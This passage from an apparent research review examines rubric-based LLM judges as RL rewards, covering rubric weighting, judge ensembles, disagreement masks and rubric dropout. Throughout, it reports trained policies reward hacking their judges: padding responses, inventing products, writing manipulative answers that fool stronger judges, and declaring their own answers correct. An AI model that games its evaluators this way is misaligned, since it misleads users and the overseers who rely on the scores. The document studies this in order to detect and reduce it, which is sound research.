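Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel models to compare the trained policy with the untrained one without showing them the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, panel judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of task prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the trained policy lost:

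| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize false statements or other unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

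More judges or repeated runs can't correct this. They bring the reward closer to the average verdict on the listed criteria, and a false statement that no criterion covers doesn't affect that average. More criteria from the same source wouldn't help much if nine tenths of their weight again went to content that should be present. In generalizability theory, the missing requirements are outside the universe that the rubric samples, so even a reward with a reliability of 1 would omit them.

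A better judge still reduced the drop in the overall rating. The rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The losses under the weak judge therefore combine judge error with the gaps in the rubric, while those under the strong judge are closer to the effect of the gaps alone.

The size of that effect depends on the instructions given to the judges without the rubric. They were told that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it creates some of the preference for the untrained policy. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Responses to those questions grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, which is a more likely reason for the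 smaller effect than the one Mahmoud and colleagues give, HealthBench's more balanced criteria. The criteria can't explain the ratings, because these judges were given none and the policy had trained on the same rubrics as before.

A developer who ran a G-study before training would probably have approved this reward, since the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts. Totaling the weight given to each kind of criterion would have revealed the imbalance without any rollouts. The developer could also make the scoring method a facet and compare rankings with and without the rubric. This comparison might show little difference on early rollouts, because the responses had not yet become long.

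In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that missing criteria cause such problems, because they added the criteria and trained again. They trained a shopping assistant with several rewards, and the table shows results for three of them.

| Training reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by a program | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
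| Criteria for each task prompt | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| The same, with five general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

The criteria written for each task prompt made the assistant more helpful but also more likely to repeat itself and invent products. The developers knew to look for these faults, so they could target them with the five general criteria. These removed most of the faults and lowered helpfulness by less than one point.

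Rubric rewards don't always have this side effect. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a rubric based on expert guidance, and the gains also appeared when two judges rated the answers without the rubric. One of these judges came from a different model family than the training judge. Both saw a correct reference answer, which makes false statements easier to notice.

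### Judgment quality and the trained policy

If accurate or stable judgments led to better policies, a developer could choose a judge by measuring those qualities, without training anything. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using two small policies and two training judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and science questions. They kept the rubrics fixed and changed how the judge gave its verdicts. They measured accuracy against the combined judgment of three stronger models, and stability by having the judge assess the same response five times. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies.

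They first compared having the judge give an explanation and then a verdict, a verdict and then an explanation, or only a verdict. Verdicts alone were the most repeatable but produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16, including ties, and was the most accurate method in 5 of 8 settings. These results suggest that a judge's accuracy is a better guide to policy quality than its repeatability, but the evidence is weak because many of the policies differed by less than one percentage point.

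Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Measured accuracy fell in all four settings with that judge, while stability rose in seven of the eight settings overall. These results don't show whether accuracy or stability mattered more, because the measures change with the scale. For example, a judge that moves from 5 to 6 between runs counts as 90% consistent, while one that moves from yes to no counts as 0% consistent.

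Checking all criteria in one call, rather than in separate calls, lowered both accuracy and repeatability in seven of eight settings. Policies trained with the single-call judge were better in 6 of 16 comparisons and worse in 10. Because accuracy and repeatability fell together, this comparison can't separate their effects either. The smaller judge also became more lenient when given the whole rubric, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle.

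Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured how often the reward failed to distinguish responses. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group of eight that have equal rewards. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal, which leaves GRPO no training signal from those groups. The table shows the settings with the largest changes. Policy scores are percentages on an outside benchmark and on new task prompts from the training source.

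| Policy, judge and domain | Method | Tie rate | Uniformity rate | Outside benchmark | New task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| | Verdict alone | 69.4% | 38.8% | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | Separate calls | 26.3% | 2.6% | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| | One call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 54.7 | 49.4 |
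| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | Separate calls | 32.5% | 4.7% | 37.1 | 30.2 |
| | One call | 57.0% | 25.3% | 33.2 | 30.6 |

In the first pair of rows, doubling the tie rate did not harm the policy. In the other two pairs, the effects ranged from a small gain to a loss of 3.9 points. The rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, while the scores are averages over several runs, so the match is imperfect. A more basic reason for the weak relationship is that a low tie rate is useful only if the differences in reward reflect differences in quality. Adding a random number to every reward, for example, would remove all ties without giving the policy any information.

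A G-study that measured only run noise would have favored verdicts alone, which rarely produced the best policy. A more useful study would compare several judges on groups of rollouts and estimate how much of the within-group variance the judges share. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not report this quantity, so their results do not test whether Eρ² predicts the trained policy.

### Replacing the training judge

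*QUBRIC* also directly compares training judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with each of three judges, keeping the task prompts and rubrics fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated all the policies on difficult requests and creative writing from Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a test of legal work.

| Training judge | Difficult requests | Creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
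| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training with the three judges produced similar policies, although at least two judges make very different mistakes. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected one, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. Part of this difference comes from overall severity, which cancels within a group. The annotators had seen the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their labels.

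The main weakness of the comparison is that Sonnet 4.6 is both a training judge and the evaluator. If this had mattered much, the policy trained with Sonnet should have had an advantage, but it did not score highest on any of the three tests. The comparison also cannot detect an error that all three judges share. The judges did differ on length. Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and its policy reached the length limit more often.

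These results contrast with *Judging the Judges* (Liu and colleagues), where the choice among five judges mattered about as much as training itself. The wording of the criteria may explain some of the difference. *QUBRIC*'s rubrics state the content that a response must contain, so the judge needs less knowledge. On such criteria, four judges agreed with a reference judge at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On criteria that let the judge set the standard, kappa was 0.61, but there were only 59 of these. A G-study could have shown before training whether the three judges rank rollouts alike, which error counts can't show because they also include differences in severity.

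*Autorubric* trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the only training judge, then checked the result with GPT-5.4 mini. When Gemini 3 Flash graded the policy on 81 separate task prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4 mini graded newly sampled responses from both versions of the policy, the score rose from 0.772 to 0.795. This smaller gain of 0.023 could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

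The smaller gain might mean that the policy had adapted to Gemini, but the new responses may also have differed by luck. The first estimate is probably too high as well, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 task prompts. Having GPT-5.4 mini grade the original responses would have ruled out chance differences between the responses, and we calculate that this would take about 1,200 verdicts. Later in training, the score fell to 0.629 under Gemini itself. Reward hacking against Gemini can't explain that decline, because it would have raised Gemini's scores.

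### Mistakes that stronger judges share

A stronger judge can reveal a weaker judge's error only if it doesn't make the same error. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train policies. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed responses, but they had very different effects when used to train policies. Policies trained with the direct judges earned rising rewards from those judges but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B, and rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not solve the problem. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

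Those high scores were misleading because the policies had learned a kind of manipulative response that both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard, overrated. In creative writing, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a widening gap between the training judge and a stronger judge as the sign of reward hacking, but here both judges gave high scores, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses. A G-study that included all of these judges would have counted their shared weakness as signal. Before training, the policies may also have produced too few manipulative responses for the weakness to matter.

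Researchers can see a shared mistake directly when they have an answer key. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate reached a threshold set by Yue and Vance.

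When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy learned that answer for that question, with little effect on others. When a judge rejected most of the correct answers in a category, the effect spread much further. In one strict setting, the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in a training set of 750 questions. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, then replied "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in the training set. With that reply blocked, it still gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused.

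Strict judging alone explains part of this effect. In a control experiment, random rejections made Llama refuse equally often overall, and it stopped giving 50% of these capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. Llama refused to give 5% of the new former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

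A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers and led to refusal rates of 85% and 95%. A G-study would probably have missed the problem too. The twelve questions make up only 1.6% of the training set, so they barely affect an average variance component, and agreement between the judges would make the rejections look reliable. The policies' overall accuracy and refusal rates also looked normal. Finding the error requires correct answers and a separate error rate for each kind of question.

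## Experiments that change how judges and criteria are sampled during training

A decision study usually recommends sampling more widely from the facet that causes the most error. Researchers have tried this during training by having two judges score each rollout and by changing which criteria count at each step. Averaging the two judges' scores did not work better than using the better judge alone. Scoring each group on a random subset of its rubric's criteria reduced exploitation, even though it made each reward noisier.

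### Five judges with the same rubrics

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical task prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues and changed only the judge. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Each of the 100 training steps used eight task prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-4o mini then graded the policies on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench.

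| Training judge | HealthBench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | 0.246 to 0.267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.286 to 0.307 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299 to 0.320 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.312 to 0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328 to 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.329 to 0.349 |

The best and worst judges differ by 0.043, slightly more than the gain from training with the worst one. The ranking of judges also depends on the domain. In science, scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 0.345 to 0.406 depending on the judge, and training with DeepSeek, nearly the best judge in medicine, gave the lowest score.

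The science scores are averages over five training runs. The medical scores appear to come from one run each, and their intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs with the same judge.

### Averaging two judges

When Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek, the policy scored 0.307, better than with Gemini alone but 0.031 worse than with DeepSeek alone. This seems at first to contradict the variance model, in which a second judge halves the error from disagreement between judges.

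But the model treats judges as interchangeable, and adding Gemini brings the reward closer to a standard that is partly Gemini's. If Gemini's standard is worse than DeepSeek's, the reward can become more reliable but less valid. A plain average also gives more influence to the judge whose ratings vary more, whether or not that judge is more accurate.

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini are a fairer test, because each alone led to almost the same score. A confidence-weighted average of the two gave 0.330, which was again no improvement. But the expected benefit is small even in theory. In Sunkavalli's essay data, a second judge raised the reliability from 0.72 to 0.84. The correlation with the true advantages is the square root of the reliability, so it would rise from 0.85 to 0.92, or by 8%. If the gain from training grew by the same 8%, the score would rise by less than 0.007, which is within the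 margin of error.

The result therefore doesn't refute the variance model, but it shows that developers can't assume a projected rise in Eρ² will raise the policy's score.

### Confidence weighting and the disagreement mask

Liu and colleagues propose two changes to the plain average and call the combined method RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles).

The first change, confidence weighting, uses the probability p(k) that a judge assigns to each rating k from 1 to 5, instead of only the rating it outputs. The software calculates the expected rating E, the variance V around it, and a weight:

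E = Σ k·p(k)  V = Σ (k − E)²·p(k)  weight = 1 / (1 + V)

The reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings, divided by 5. Suppose one judge gives 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. Another judge gives equal probability to 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

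The expected rating equals the average of unlimited draws of that one digit, so it removes this part of the run noise without extra sampling. However, the weights change from rollout to rollout, so differences in judge severity again affect comparisons within the group. Suppose a lenient judge expects a 4 and a strict judge a 3 for each of two rollouts. If both judges are certain about the first rollout, its reward is 0.70. If the strict judge is unsure about the second, with a variance of 1, that rollout's reward is 0.73 only because the strict judge counts for less.

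The second change, the disagreement mask, excludes a rollout from the update if the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold, here 1.2 points (30% of the scale). The software replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the remaining rollouts, which makes its advantage zero. In this invented group, the judges' ratings of rollout C differ by two points, so the mask excludes it.

| Rollout | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | Advantage without mask | Advantage with mask |
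|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.28 | 0.31 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.39 | −1.54 |

Without the mask, training would reinforce C most strongly. The mask removes C's effect on training and excludes its high reward from the group mean, so B's advantage changes from negative to positive.

| Judges | Reward | HealthBench score |
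|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, mask | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Plain average, mask | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence-weighted, mask | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini, with DeepSeek used only for the mask | GPT-4o mini's rating, mask | 0.342 |

The best combination beat the best single judge by 0.025. The mask helped in two of the comparisons, but the policy did worse with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini than with either judge alone. Adding the mask to GPT-4o mini's own ratings raised the score by only 0.003.

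The mask compares raw ratings, so a constant difference in severity between the judges can also trigger it, even though that difference would have cancelled within the group. In four further runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the mask removed 25% of 25,600 rollouts. GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of the removed rollouts. The mask may therefore work more by withholding credit that only the lenient judge would give than by removing random disagreement.

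In one example, the rubric required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. DeepSeek's expected rating was 1.96 and GPT-4o mini's was 4.99. GPT-4o mini had put almost all its probability on 5, so confidence weighting would have given its mistake nearly full weight, whereas the mask removed the rollout.

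### How much could be training luck

Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold for Gemini and DeepSeek, and tested the policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

| Threshold | Rollouts removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Removing 2% of rollouts lowered the score by 0.041, while removing 5% raised it by 0.016. Such similar masks seem unlikely to have opposite effects, so training runs probably differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the mask. The difference between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.35 is larger than the spread between the five judges, so some of that spread could also be due to chance.

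Tests of other confidence weights support the same conclusion. Replacing 1/(1 + V) with the judge's highest probability lowered the score on these 1,000 questions from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's score. Yet both weightings give an average of 3.71 in the two-judge example above.

The best combination of judges, RaRE, still led when a judge from another model family, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded the same responses instead of GPT-4o mini. RaRE scored 0.355, compared with 0.332 for the policy trained with DeepSeek alone. The masked average of Gemini and DeepSeek, which had appeared to beat every policy trained with a single judge, scored only 0.322. In science, RaRE scored 0.412 over five runs and the best single-judge policy scored 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

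RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 for a training run, while GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and led to a score of 0.335. Each method was run only once, so the improvement in score is less certain than the saving.

### Errors that more judges leave in place

Averaging leaves shared errors in place even with judges of equal quality, and disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these parts are independent, then for J judges:

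average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, so it doesn't include c, the error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that c can't be identified from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be exactly the same if c were part of the true quality. A disagreement mask therefore leaves shared errors untouched.

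In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems, basing the reward on the probability that a model answers "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With the policy as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to repeat its answer and add empty phrases declaring it correct.

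Averaging the judgments of the policy and three fixed models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the task prompts largely prevented the collapse, and showing it on 10% kept accuracy stable. These answers helped more than the three additional judges because they provided information about errors the judges shared.

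The choice of judges still matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models and found that the combinations resisted reward hacking better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better combinations failed where all the models made similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two judges trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

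Developers can directly correct an error that judges share if they already know about it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average response grew from 1,610 characters to 3,869 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and to 4,260 with DeepSeek, so using both judges together would not have discouraged long responses. A length penalty reduced the average with GPT-4o mini to 1,815 characters and raised the score on the 1,000 questions from 0.296 to 0.314.

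### One judge trained on the median of several

A developer can also consult several judges once, before training, and teach a cheaper judge to reproduce their combined verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about images. Several frontier models gave each response a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the median became the training label. If three models give 0, 0 and 1, the outlier raises the mean to 0.33 but leaves the median at 0.

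After training on about 58,000 criteria, the judge matched the combined labels on 95.0% of test criteria, up from 71.7%. Part of this gain came from learning the required output format. On criteria that need judgment, not just comparison with a known value, agreement rose from 77.0% to 93.1%.

These figures don't show that the median is better than one good model's verdicts, because Yu and colleagues did not train a judge on a single model's labels. The test labels also come from the same kind of vote, so a mistake that most of the frontier models make counts as correct. Policies trained with this judge scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average over 15 benchmarks than policies trained only on final answers, but their training also used more detailed criteria and a different way of combining scores.

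Yu and colleagues also tested the judge on responses designed to fool it. It wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of adversarial responses and 11.5% of those without a final answer. Where possible, the judge only extracts a value from the response, and a program compares that value with the correct one. Without the program, these rates rose to 21.2% and 15.1%, while accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95%. A reliability study on ordinary responses would therefore not have shown the program's benefit.

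### Scoring each group on a random part of the rubric

Criteria are the other facet a developer can sample differently. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, keeping at least three. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, and the software then leaves out some verdicts, so the method needs no extra calls.

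All rollouts in a group share the same mask, or selection of criteria. If each rollout had its own mask, criteria would be nested within rollouts, and one rollout could get a lower reward just because its mask kept harder criteria.

A random mask works less well if the rubric has redundant criteria. Suppose two criteria both cover clear organization and each is removed independently with a 50% chance. Both disappear only 25% of the time, so the policy usually still earns credit for organization. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording in advance and removes each group as a unit, so both disappear 50% of the time.

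Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using medical rubrics that averaged about 30 criteria and science rubrics that averaged about 27. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA. The table shows Sonnet's scores in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed | Science, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed |
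|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The 3.0-point gain came from the 4B medical policy with 50% of criteria removed, the only setting run more than once. A second run scored 23.1, no better than training on the full rubric, so the medical gains are uncertain. The science gains are more convincing because all six are positive and several are larger than the difference between those two runs.

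In all six combinations of domain and policy size, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing criteria independently. But the largest difference, 2.8 points, also comes from the 4B medical policy, and in an earlier pair of runs independent removal scored 1.1 points higher.

Neither method stopped the decline. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. The policy trained with 50% of criteria removed peaked at 69.8%, then fell 16.4 points. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. But a developer can find the peak only by paying for a stronger judge during training, such as Sonnet, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

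### Noisier updates and less exploitation

In a decision study, removing half the criteria would look like a poor choice because it makes the reward less reliable. On a small sample of science responses, the reward from a half-size rubric had a squared correlation of about 0.80 with the reward from the full rubric. In the invented example with a fixed rubric, one judge had an Eρ² of 0.75. If the noise from removing criteria is independent of the judge's errors, the reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. For Block Dropout, Yang and colleagues estimate a squared correlation of about 0.70, which would give a reliability of 0.53.

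Yet the 8B policies reached about the same peak scores with dropout as without it, and later exploited the judge less. With half the criteria removed, the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise affects shortcuts more than real improvement. Let dⱼ be how far a rollout's verdict on criterion j is above the group average, and let f be the share of criteria removed. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout's lead over its group has:

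mean = (1 − f) × Σ wⱼdⱼ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wⱼ²dⱼ²

Suppose one rollout leads by 0.5 on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of five. When half the criteria are removed at random, both lead by 0.25 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for the first and 0.11 for the second. A response that uses a trick to satisfy one criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward than one that is better in many ways.

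Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. The mean shrinks by the same factor for both rollouts, so a shortcut keeps its relative advantage on average, and zero-mean noise averages out over many updates. Dropout should therefore delay exploitation rather than prevent it, which is consistent with the remaining decline.

But slower learning alone does not explain the results. The 8B policies scored almost as high on their full training rubrics with dropout as without it (97.6% and 98.0% in medicine). Yang and colleagues also compared 8B policies at points where the training judge gave equal amounts of false credit. At 40% false credit in medicine, Sonnet's score for the policy was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without. The benefit persisted when they extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data.

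It is hard to choose from these runs what share of the criteria to remove. In medicine, the 8B policy scored between 28.5 and 30.1 with 20% to 50% of the criteria removed, and 27.7 with 60% removed, which is lower than its score with the full rubric. A version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the rollouts, scored 27.0. All of these differences are smaller than the difference between the two runs of the same 4B setting.

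### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, vary the criteria more systematically. They sort HealthBench's criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Only one class counts toward the reward in each pass through the data. They average every result over five training seeds.

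| Policy | All criteria together | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to a wider spread of rewards within each group. The average variance was 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes and 0.10 for the full rubric. But averaging fewer verdicts increases the variance even if the additional variation is noise, and GRPO removes differences in scale by dividing by the standard deviation. The order of the classes also mattered. The 4B policy scored 0.712 with random orders and 0.746 when the next class was chosen using short trial runs, which added about 30% to the training time.

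The five seeds make these gains less likely to be luck than those from RaRE or dropout. However, the scores appear to come from Qwen3-32B, which was also the main training judge, so we can't tell whether the policies wrote better answers or became better at satisfying that judge.
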